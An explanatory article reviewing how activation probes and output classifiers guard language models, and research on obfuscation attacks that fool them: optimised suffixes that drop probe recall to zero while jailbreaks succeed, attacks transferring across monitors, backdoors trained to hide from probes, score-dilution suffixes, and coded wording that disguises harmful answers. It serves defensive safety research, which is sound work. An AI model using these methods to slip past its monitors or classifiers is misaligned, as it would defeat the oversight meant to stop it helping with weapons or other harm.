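# Attacks that fool both activation probes and output classifiers in language models

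## What a probe sees, what a text classifier sees, and what independence means

Activation probes and text classifiers are automatic safeguards that developers use to stop a large language model from helping with things like weapons or cyberattacks when its refusal training fails. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it reads or writes text. A text classifier is a separate model that reads the text itself and scores it for harm. Both are in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe and a text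 classifier work together.

Using both a probe and a text classifier is appealing because an attacker who fools one still has to get past the other. Obfuscation attacks challenge that reasoning. They aim to make the model behave harmfully while the monitor gives its activations a low score, and Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that they can succeed. Activations that a probe scores as harmless while the model writes harmful text are called obfuscated. The text still has to pass a classifier that never read the activations. How much the classifier adds depends on how often the two layers miss the same cases, and researchers disagree on this.

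### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chat model for help with something dangerous and uses a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the model's training to refuse. The model splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through its layers (dozens in a large model). At each layer, it computes a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, based on the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's activations. The vector at the last prompt token can therefore carry information about the whole request. The model then writes its answer token by token, computing new activations for each one.

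A probe turns those vectors into a score. The simplest sort is the linear probe, which Kramár and colleagues trace to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid function:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The values a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one token, taken from a single layer or concatenated from several; w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps any sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive sum gives a score close to 1. Engineers find the weights by running examples labelled harmful or harmless through the model and adjusting the probe until its scores fit the labels. This does not change the guarded model.

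The probe's weights reflect whatever distinguished the two sets of training examples, which may be something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained one probe on an early layer and found that it separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful text from harmless text.

A linear probe adds very little computation, because the model already computes the activations to write its answer. The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. More elaborate probes, such as small neural networks or probes that learn which tokens to weight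 most heavily, also add little computation for the same reason. A related tool, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, needs no harmful examples because it learns what normal activations look like and flags unusual ones.

How well a probe works depends a good deal on which tokens it reads. Some probes read only the last prompt token, which gives a verdict before the model has written anything but makes that verdict depend on a single position. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that an ordinary typo can shift the activations at one token enough to break a probe that reads only there, although the disturbance fades within a handful of tokens and a slightly later reading recovers. Other probes read the tokens the model generates, so they can score the answer as it is written and combine many readings. Bailey and colleagues averaged the readings over the response, while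 Cunningham and colleagues keep a running average so that a single spike does not cut off a harmless answer. Against ordinary jailbreaks, which were not optimised to fool a probe, Bailey and colleagues got their best detection from the generated tokens. The Gemini probes read the user's input instead, and evidence about such probes does not necessarily apply to probes that read the answer.

A text classifier can score text once the model has produced it. An output classifier reads only the response, while an exchange classifier also reads the conversation that led to it. This difference matters when an attacker asks the model to disguise its answer. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, or answer in metaphors and riddles. Such a response can look innocent on its own, but it is much easier to recognise as harmful when read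 with the request.

Anthropic therefore replaced a pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the response alone, with a single exchange classifier, and paid red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) to break both versions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The new system had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt and used about 50% more computation. The comparison is rough because two is a small count and the two systems guarded different models.

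An attacker wants the output text, which has to stay useful to whoever receives it. The activations are only an intermediate product, and since the attacker doesn't care what they look like, they can be changed in any way that leaves the answer intact.

### Thresholds, recall and judges

A monitor gives each case a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Most people who use a chat model mean no harm, so even a small rate of false alarms annoys many of them. Researchers therefore usually fix that rate first, then measure how many harmful cases the monitor catches. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. The miss rate is the remainder, so a recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%.

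Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, through each monitor and set the threshold at the score that only the top 100 exceeded, a false positive rate of 1%. Karne then kept the thresholds fixed while the monitors scored harmful requests. The 1% rate is specific to that pool of harmless prompts, and on a second collection of real chats the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Recall can also change sharply with the threshold. Bailey and colleagues warn that in a few of their tests a monitor would have caught far more at 2% false positives than at 1%. Two recall figures are comparable only if their thresholds were set on similar harmless traffic. False positive limits also differ between papers, and Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter one of 0.1%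 for their classifiers.

Experiments on attacks also need a judge, a grader that decides whether an output was in fact harmful and is separate from the safeguard under test. Without a judge, an attack that made the model produce gibberish would count as a success, since no safeguard would flag gibberish. Judges are usually language models themselves, and they are not perfectly consistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their judge the same response twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of the pairs.

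The most important measure for a pair of layers is the joint pass rate, the share of attack attempts that produce output the judge rates harmful but neither the probe nor the text classifier flags. An attack has a low joint pass rate if it always fools the probe but rarely gets a harmful answer, or if it always gets a harmful answer but the text classifier flags it.

### What the attacker has to work with

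Published attacks assume very different levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how a small change to the input would alter both the output and the probe's score. This makes it possible to use an embedding suffix, a block of freely chosen input vectors appended to a prompt, which need not correspond to real words. A gray-box attacker has only part of this information. In the gray-box test by Bailey and colleagues, the attacker could see the model's next-token probabilities and the probe's output, and had to search for a token suffix, a string of real tokens appended to the prompt. A black-box attacker can only send text and see what comes back.

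Somebody who types into a commercial chat window has only black-box access and cannot submit an embedding suffix. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home has white-box access, but could also just leave the probe out. White-box results are therefore mostly useful for studying the worst case, including whether activations that fool a given probe exist and how hard they are to reach. They are weaker evidence of what an outsider would manage. It also matters whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. Even when an attack evades an activation monitor, it may reduce the model's task performance, a loss known as the obfuscation tax.

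### When misses multiply

Take a probe and a text classifier that both score every case, where a flag from either is enough to block. (A cascade, in which a cheap first classifier decides which cases a costlier second one sees, needs different arithmetic.) Harmful output gets through only if both layers miss it, and the probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)

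The probability that both layers miss a case always equals the probe's miss rate times the classifier's miss rate on the cases the probe missed. The layers are independent when that second rate equals the classifier's overall miss rate, so a miss by the probe makes a miss by the classifier neither more nor less likely.

An invented example shows how much depends on that factor. Suppose the probe misses 100 of 1,000 harmful responses (10%) and the classifier misses 50 (5%). If their misses are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the probe's 100 misses, so 5 responses (0.5%) get past both. If the classifier instead misses half of the probe's misses, 50 responses (5%) get past both. Those 50 are all the misses the classifier has, so the probe catches nothing that the classifier would have missed. Each layer's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing the layers separately could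 not tell the two cases apart.

There is a continuous range between these two cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the joint miss rate with a correlation term:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the independent case, ρ is zero and the joint rate is the product of the two miss rates. In the invented example, a ρ of 0.2 raises the joint rate from 0.5% to about 1.8%. The 5% case corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69, the highest value possible with miss rates of 10% and 5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an additional layer with correlated misses still helps whenever it blocks something the other layer lets through. It helps less than the product would suggest.

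Some pairs of real safeguards miss dangerous actions almost independently, while others often miss the same ones. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Two gates built on language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both gates would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. One of these gates was also paired with a layer of fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on its own. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

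Yang tested no probes, so the results don't show that a probe and a text classifier are different enough to fail independently. A probe has more in common with a text classifier than a list of rules does, because engineers train both probes and classifiers on labelled examples of harm, sometimes the same examples. Some cases may also be hard for any detector. Yang estimated that such shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between the language-model gates, depending on how it is measured.

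### Independent on which inputs?

A detector's miss rate depends on the inputs it is tested on, and so does the correlation between two detectors' misses. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another, with no attacker involved. An attacker can shift the inputs much further. On Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, a probe trained by Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 100 fluent prompts produced by an automated search. On Llama-2, a model of similar age that refuses more readily, the equivalent probe still blocked 49% of the prompts from the search.

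A low joint miss rate on collected attacks is reassuring about similar attacks, but it need not hold for an attack built to fool both layers. If two layers jointly miss 0.5% of a test set, an attacker can search for inputs like the ones both layers missed, or for inputs that nobody thought to include in the test set, instead of drawing cases at random. The 0.5% figure doesn't show whether such inputs exist or how much effort it takes to find them. Yang likewise says of the agent gates that a deployer who faces an adaptive attacker cannot rely on the near-independence measured there.

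Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three ways to test a layered defense. The first is to attack each layer separately and note which harmful tasks succeed against both, though the prompts that beat the probe then differ from those that beat the classifier. The second is to show both layers the same prompts, which is the case the formula for joint misses describes. The third is to attack the assembled system. These experiments give different answers, so none can replace another. For a stack of six safeguards on Vicuna, separate attacks gave an estimate that 47% of harmful tasks would get through, while a direct attack on the whole stack got 57% through.

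This distinction is easy to miss with obfuscation attacks. When an attack targets only a probe, running its output through a text classifier tests both on shared inputs. If the classifier still catches the output, that shows that fooling the probe does not fool the classifier as a side effect. The test does not measure how often an attacker who optimises against both would succeed.

This work has led to three views of how probes and text classifiers work together. Bailey and colleagues give reason to think that a model can produce the same harmful behaviour from so many different activations that an attacker can reshape them to fool any probe. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that probes and text classifiers fail in different ways, so using both stops attacks that would get past either one alone. Karne argues that both already miss the same requests, even when no attacker is trying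 to fool them, because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

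## The view that activations can be reshaped to fool any probe

A model's activations cause its output, which gives some reason to hope that a probe can detect harm in the activations that produce it. Bailey and colleagues began their work with that hope. In *Dodging Latent Space Detectors*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, three of them explain that a model doesn't plant a sophisticated backdoor in someone's code by accident, so something in its activations must be responsible. There might also be fewer ways for a model to compute a harmful answer than to word one. A monitor that recognised all of those computations would be very hard to evade, even for an attacker who could disguise the text.

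The hope that probes can resist these attacks depends on harmful activations having something in common that a classifier can learn. The simplest case is a single "harmfulness direction". Suppose a model could write harmful text only when its activations pointed far enough in that direction. Nobody could then fool a linear probe with matching weights, because any change that lowered its score enough to fool it would also stop the harmful output.

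Bailey and colleagues propose instead that a model can produce the same behaviour from many different patterns of activations. A probe learns only from the patterns its training examples produce, and its score for any other pattern is an extrapolation. An attacker who can push the model into an unfamiliar pattern that still leads to the harmful answer may therefore get the probe to score that pattern as harmless.

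A linear probe on 4,096 activation values computes one weighted sum of them, so the values can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the sum. That may not be enough to hide harmful behavior from the probe, because the model's later layers might depend on the same sum. To find out, somebody has to search for activations that lead to harm and still get a low score.

### An objective with two terms

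Bailey and colleagues define obfuscation relative to a particular monitor, so activations that fool one monitor may be obvious to another. Their attack looks for an input x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L_beh(M(x)) + λ × L_obf(R(x))

M(x) is the model's output, and R(x) is its activations. The behaviour loss, L_beh, is small when the model does what the attacker wants. The obfuscation loss, L_obf, is small when the monitor's score is low, and in most of the experiments it equals that score.

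In the experiments on harmfulness, the researchers pair each harmful request with a harmful answer written in advance. The behaviour loss is the cross-entropy on that answer, which measures how unlikely the model finds it:

L_beh = −Σ log P(yₜ | request, suffix, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t of the prepared answer. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The search adjusts the suffix until the prepared answer is likely and the monitor's score on the accompanying activations is low. The model then writes its own answer, which may or may not be harmful.

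The weight λ sets how much the attacker trades one goal for the other. When λ is zero, the objective is that of an ordinary jailbreak. When λ is very large, the monitor's score dominates the objective, and the suffix may no longer get the model to comply. The goals can conflict because a suffix that makes the model comply more reliably also tends to make its answers more consistently harmful, which should make them easier to detect. Bailey and colleagues therefore report both the jailbreak rate and the monitor's recall for every attack. Neither term of the objective includes a text classifier.

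### The model and its monitors

The target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model that Meta released in 2024. The harmless training examples were ordinary requests and innocent questions that chat models often refuse by mistake, all with answers generated by Llama. The harmful examples were plain requests with prepared harmful answers, and no probe was trained on jailbreaks.

The researchers tested several kinds of supervised probe, which learn from labelled examples. The simplest, the mean-difference probe, subtracts the average harmless activations from the average harmful ones and measures how closely a new case's activations align with the resulting direction. The researchers also tested linear probes fitted by logistic regression, and MLP probes, small neural networks that can learn a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations.

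Their main OOD detector fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to harmless activations and scores a new vector a by its distance from the centre:

score(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) / n

The vector μ is the average of the harmless activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, and n is the number of values in the vector. If the vector had only one value, the score would be the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. Moving away from the average in a direction where harmless activations vary a lot therefore raises the score less than moving the same distance in a direction where they hardly vary.

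Each monitor had an input-based version, which read only the last prompt token, and a generation-based version, which read the tokens of the answer. Both versions computed scores at many layers and averaged them. The judge was StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores whether a response gives real help with a harmful request. All recall figures are for a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate.

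### Ordinary jailbreaks do not fool good probes

Before attacking the probes, Bailey and colleagues checked how well they handled ordinary jailbreaks. They ran a range of known methods against Llama and kept only the attempts that produced a harmful answer. Logistic regression and MLP probes caught more than 90% of the cases for the median type of jailbreak. The February 2025 version of the paper gives these recall figures:

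| Type of jailbreak | Mean difference, last prompt token | Logistic regression, last prompt token | MLP, last prompt token | MLP, generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token suffix found by automated search | 16% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Request reworded by another language model | 0.4% | 64% | 83% | 97% |
| Prompt evolved from templates | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
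| Conversation over several turns | 33% | 76% | 87% | 91% |
| Opening of the answer supplied by the attacker | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Assorted other methods | 29% | 59% | 66% | 90% |

These results support the original hope. Probes trained only on plain harmful requests usually detected the same kinds of request after someone had reworded them, surrounded them with examples or added a strange suffix. The activations for the plain and disguised requests must have had something in common.

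The mean-difference probe is an exception. When it read the last prompt token, it missed every prompt evolved from templates and nearly every reworded request. Some probes are so weak that an attacker can get past them without trying to, so an attack on a probe is stronger evidence about activations in general if the probe first performed well against ordinary jailbreaks.

### Suffixes made of vectors and suffixes made of words

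The most successful attacks used embedding suffixes, which require white-box access. For each monitor, the researchers optimised one universal suffix on a set of harmful requests and tested it on held-out requests. In the best cases for the attacker, the monitor's recall fell from 100% to 0% while about 90% of the jailbreaks succeeded. According to the 2025 abstract, the attacks could "often" achieve this result. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, includes the same figures but omits the word "often".

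An unusual block of vectors might lower a probe's recall even if it wasn't optimised to fool the probe, so the researchers also optimised embedding suffixes without the monitor term. Recall generally stayed high against those suffixes. The collapse in recall therefore came from optimising against the monitor.

Bailey and colleagues also showed that an attacker with this access can arrange a monitor's scores into a picture. Their monitor produced a score for every layer and token, so the scores could be displayed as a grid of light and dark cells. They found a suffix that turned the grid into a QR code linking to their website while the model answered a harmful request. The suffix had to raise some scores and lower others, which is harder than lowering them all.

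Token suffixes worked less well. The attacker had only gray-box access and searched for a separate suffix for each of 20 harmful requests. Recall dropped for every probe, but generation-based probes still caught some of the attacks, and fewer jailbreaks succeeded than with embedding suffixes. The researchers found no universal token suffix that worked. One popular search method failed altogether, and the method that succeeded needed long runs.

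Twenty requests is a small sample. Even zero recall would leave some doubt, because a probe that catches 14% of such attacks would miss all 20 about one time in 20.

The gap between embedding attacks and token attacks matters for the many-patterns hypothesis. An attacker can adjust an embedding suffix in tiny steps, but a token suffix can only use the vectors of real tokens. Embedding attacks show that some activations both lead to harm and fool the probe, but text may not be able to produce all of them. Bailey and colleagues expect better search methods to close much of the gap, which is plausible but not yet shown.

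### Why fooling one monitor often fools another

An attacker may not know which monitor a developer uses, so Bailey and colleagues tested each embedding suffix against monitors it had not been optimised to fool. Suffixes that fooled a logistic regression probe also fooled MLP probes, even though an MLP can learn a more complicated boundary. Suffixes optimised against generation-based probes fooled input-based ones, but the reverse did not hold.

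Suffixes that fooled supervised probes did not fool the OOD detectors, but suffixes optimised against an OOD detector fooled input-based probes, even though the detector was not trained to recognise harm.

A one-dimensional example suggests why. Suppose harmless activations lie between −1 and 1, harmful ones lie around 5, and a probe flags everything above 3. An attack that only has to fool the probe could end up at −10. The probe would pass it, but an OOD detector would flag it because it is far from the harmless activations. To fool the OOD detector, an attack has to land near the range from −1 to 1, which is also below the probe's threshold. Bailey and colleagues draw a similar picture in two dimensions and call it speculation. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the picture doesn't explain why generation-based probes are harder to fool in this way.

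Transfer also appeared in a model with a different internal defence, circuit breakers, which trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful inputs so that its output becomes incoherent. An embedding suffix with no monitor term in its objective jailbroke this model on 95% of harmful requests and also got past many of the probes. The researchers suggest that the training had in effect built a harmfulness detector into the model, and that a suffix capable of fooling it would tend to fool external probes too. However, generation-based probes still caught the attacks, though with lower scores, and the input-based OOD detector did better than it had on the ordinary model.

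Keeping the monitor secret is therefore a weak defence, since an attacker with white-box access can optimise against a stand-in and may defeat the real monitor. The results also suggest that adding a second, similar probe will do little against such an attacker. Adding an OOD detector helps more if the attacker targets only the probe, but much of that benefit disappears if the attacker targets the detector.

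### From this probe to any probe

In the experiments, the researchers could find an attack that fooled the monitor for many monitors that were held fixed. This does not show that every possible probe is vulnerable. The 2025 abstract referred to "a fundamental challenge to latent-space defenses". The ICLR abstract calls the results "nuanced" and reports that some probe architectures are more robust than others, but it still concludes that monitors of this kind are not robust to adversarial attack.

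The view would be false if "any probe" included every function of the activations. The model computes next-token probabilities from its last layer of activations, so those activations must contain what it needs to write the harmful text. A monitor could finish that computation for each token and classify the resulting text, but it would then effectively be a text classifier. The interesting claim is about small classifiers trained on labelled activations.

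In the suffix experiments, the attacker also had the advantage of moving last, because the probe stayed fixed while the search adapted to it. Bailey and colleagues tried the opposite order in an experiment on backdoors, where an attacker secretly trains a model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appears. The attacker altered the model first, and the defender then trained new monitors on the altered model. An attacker who had prepared for both supervised probes and OOD detectors still defeated both. This attacker's model complied with 94.9% of triggered requests, compared with 95.5% for a model backdoored without any attempt at concealment.

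The researchers found that hiding the backdoor from one logistic regression probe was not enough, because a new probe trained on slightly different data could learn a slightly different direction and still detect it. They succeeded after optimising against dozens of probes forced to point in different directions. TED, an out-of-distribution detector they had not attacked, still worked. The attack also requires complete control over the model's training, which ordinary users don't have.

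The best evidence that many activation patterns can fool a probe comes from a contest in which the defender kept retraining an input-based probe and the attacker still found new suffixes after more than 70 rounds. That result is hard to explain if only a few patterns work, although the researchers could not rule out that the attacker would have run out of them in a longer contest.

But a probe can also fail because it never learned to recognise harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) collects earlier findings of this sort. Wang and colleagues found that probes reading the last token had learned particular trigger words. Schwarz tested whether probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, and their AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above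 a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. An attacker might fool probes like these by changing the signals they wrongly associate with harm, without much changing the model's representation of harm. That would be evidence that the probes were poor, but little evidence about how many patterns can produce harmful behaviour.

An attacker can also exploit the way a probe combines its readings. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a white-box attacker appended tokens with very low harm scores to harmful prompts, which lowered the average score over the whole prompt. The probe flagged every prompt without the suffix and none with it, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95%. The model complied at the same 95% rate when it had no defence, so the suffix only had to evade the probe and did not have to jailbreak the model.

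With the same suffix added, a probe that gave more weight to the harmful part of the prompt still flagged every case, as did one that used the highest score of any token. Text added at the end cannot change the readings on the harmful request, which comes before it. The attack worked by adding more readings to the average, without reshaping the harmful activations. An attacker who rewrites the request can change the readings on it, but the experiment did not test this.

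Bailey and colleagues' suffixes had more scope to change what the probes read. Their probes read activations at the last prompt token and the tokens of the answer, all of which come after the suffix and can be affected by it. A suffix has less influence on a probe that reads the harmful request directly, but that probe has to recognise the harm before the model has answered.

Other findings suggest that representations are more stable. The host of The Cognitive Revolution was not convinced that models represent the same concept in many ways, and cited *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). If one direction can control refusal, the model's internal organisation may be simpler than the many-patterns hypothesis suggests. However, refusing is different from recognising harm, and *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*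 cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found the two encoded separately. A direction that explains a model's behaviour on normal prompts may also stop explaining it once someone optimises the input.

Activations can move a long way without much effect on the answer. In *Latent Undertow*, typos rotated a probe's input vector by 43 to 56 degrees, while the model's response stayed substantially the same. But there seem to be limits. Bailey and colleagues tried and failed to find a universal embedding suffix that would make activations nearly perpendicular to the originals while preserving the model's behaviour. The output was mostly incoherent by the time the activations had rotated about 73 degrees, the angle between those of two unrelated conversations. These limits offer a defender little protection, since an attacker can cross a probe's boundary with a much smaller change.

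Attacks on other systems have had mixed results. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the opening tokens of an answer. The attacker chose from 21 variants of an attack, using the one with the lowest probe score. The probe on a Llama model still caught 65% of these attacks, and 30% succeeded. The probe on a Mistral model caught none, but it also missed attacks that had not been chosen for their low scores. The researchers had trained it on a single type of jailbreak, so it may have failed more because its training was narrow than because activations are flexible. Choosing from 21 variants is also a much weaker search than those Bailey and colleagues used, so the 65% figure may not hold against a stronger attacker.

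*BASIS* (2026) used white-box attacks on a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model has to process. The defence uses one probe to detect hidden instructions and another to predict whether the model will obey them. Suffixes optimised against the first probe often hijacked the undefended model, but they did not consistently get through the whole defence. Attacks on the second probe weakened the defence more. The experiment had only 50 cases per condition. *BASIS* reports no attack that targeted both probes at once, so it is unclear how well the defence would survive one.

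Even the gray-box token attacks relied on a score from the experiment, whereas a commercial chat service may reveal only whether it blocked a request. Bailey and colleagues suggest finding suffixes on an open-weight model and trying them on a different model, but they did not test whether obfuscation would transfer.

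## The view that internal and external layers fail differently

An attacker who reshapes a model's activations can get past a probe, but the harmful text still has to get past a separate classifier. Disguising the text may fool the classifier, but the model must still represent its meaning to write a useful answer, and a probe may detect that meaning in the activations. An attacker facing both layers has to fool both with the same answer. Cunningham and colleagues offer the best evidence that combining the layers helps in practice.

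When a model uses food flavourings as code names for chemical reagents, for example, it has to keep track of which reagent each flavouring stands for to name the right one at each step, so its activations must carry that information. An exchange classifier could work out the code from the conversation, but it is usually a smaller model than the one it guards and may fail to follow a code that the larger model can use.

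Conversely, a suffix optimised to lower a probe's score exploits the guarded model's activations. The text classifier is a separate network with different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the suffix to fool it too. If the answer gives plain instructions for making a weapon, a good classifier should flag it regardless of the guarded model's activations.

Both halves of the argument rest on assumptions. A model's activations can carry the meaning of a disguised request without a particular probe detecting it, especially if the probe was trained on plain requests. An attacker who fools the probe might also disguise the text, although disguises tend to make the model's answers worse. Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojan-Speak* that probes could still detect harmful content that fine-tuned models had hidden from text classifiers, which gives the first half some support,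 though from a different kind of attack.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, goes further, claiming that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This claim is hard to reconcile with Bailey and colleagues' embedding suffixes, though it is more plausible for attackers who can only send text. Cunningham and colleagues did not test an attack optimised against their probe, so their results don't settle whether the claim is true.

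### How Anthropic trained its probe

For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. They compared it with two text-based exchange classifiers, a "small" one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one about a third of that size.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. This causes a problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to something dangerous. An ordinary loss function would push the probe to score that opening as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on about 0.5 for both. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token according to the probe's own score there:

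wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's weighted sum before the sigmoid, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If τ is 1 and an exchange has only two scores, 2 and −2, the first gets 98% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later turns dangerous. In a harmless exchange, a single confident harm score gets most of the weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because one flag would cut off the answer.

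The probe performed worse without the weighting or the averaging, and worse again when it read fewer layers. The results below therefore apply to a carefully designed probe, and a simpler one may not complement a text classifier as well.

### The test on 7,000 collected exchanges

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. None of them had contributed to the classifiers' training data. Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations and used language models to grade the answers for harmful detail.

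The attack success rate against the all-layer probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the extra-small text classifier and almost as well as the small one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

An attack success rate can be lower than the miss rate on harmful answers, because some attacks don't produce a harmful answer. If only half of the exchanges had contained harmful answers, for example, a success rate of 1.4% would mean that the probe missed 2.8% of the harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success, since a user could read much of a harmful answer before the system cuts it off.

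The researchers then combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their scores:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The probe and the small text classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below either one's alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though running both takes more compute than running one with a probe. The researchers chose the weight α for each pair to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes every pair look a little better than it should. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so this tuning can't account for much of their advantage.

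The improvement is good evidence that the probe adds something useful, but it doesn't directly measure how often both layers miss the same attack. Some of it could come from scoring harmless conversations more accurately. Suppose the probe scores chemistry homework too high, while the text classifier does the same for violent fiction. Averaging the two layers' scores reduces both errors, so engineers can lower the threshold and still flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations. The lower threshold would catch more attacks even if the two layers agreed on the score of every attack.

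### What a rank correlation shows about joint misses

To explain why the probe helped more than a second text classifier, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the classifiers' scores on the red-team exchanges. This statistic compares the order in which two classifiers rank the same cases, from least to most suspicious. If there are no ties, the formula is:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

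Here n is the number of exchanges and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of exchange i. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The probe correlated less with the small text classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more independent errors.

The rank correlation can't establish that conclusion. Suppose two monitors each score the same ten harmful answers, and each misses only the one it scores lowest. If their rankings are identical except that the bottom two answers are swapped, the correlation is 0.99, but they miss different answers. The correlation drops to −0.45 if they give the same answer the lowest score and rank the other nine in opposite orders, even though both then miss the same answer.

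The examples are extreme, but real tests have the same problem. A good classifier misses only a small share of attacks, the ones with the lowest scores, so the rank correlation depends mostly on the order of the remaining attacks, which both layers flag.

A lower rank correlation is still encouraging because it should mean fewer shared misses, provided the two classifiers' scores are related in much the same way across their whole range. The lower correlation and the benefit from averaging make it likely that the probe and the text classifier respond to partly different features. A more direct test would compare the share of harmful answers that both miss at fixed thresholds with the product of their individual miss rates. Cunningham and colleagues do not report that share.

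The choice of exchanges may also have favoured the probe. Anthropic's earlier red-teaming campaigns targeted systems guarded only by text classifiers, and red-teamers tend to develop the methods that work best against their target. If the test exchanges came from those campaigns, they would include many attempts to fool a text classifier and few, if any, to fool a probe. The exchanges were also a fixed collection, so no attacker could adjust a prompt in response to the probe's output.

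### What red-teamers found in the production system

In the production system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange, and a text classifier also evaluates it if the probe's score is high enough. Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to break the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

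Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one method that got answers to all eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues define the term more broadly, as a method that works on a majority of the target questions. The one serious vulnerability produced answers to more than five of the eight, so it would count under the broader definition.

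The red-teamers reached the model through an API. Anthropic gave them sample questions with the rubrics used to grade answers, but their access was otherwise black-box. They had no gradients to guide their search and had to learn what worked by trial and error. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who can optimise directly against a similar probe.

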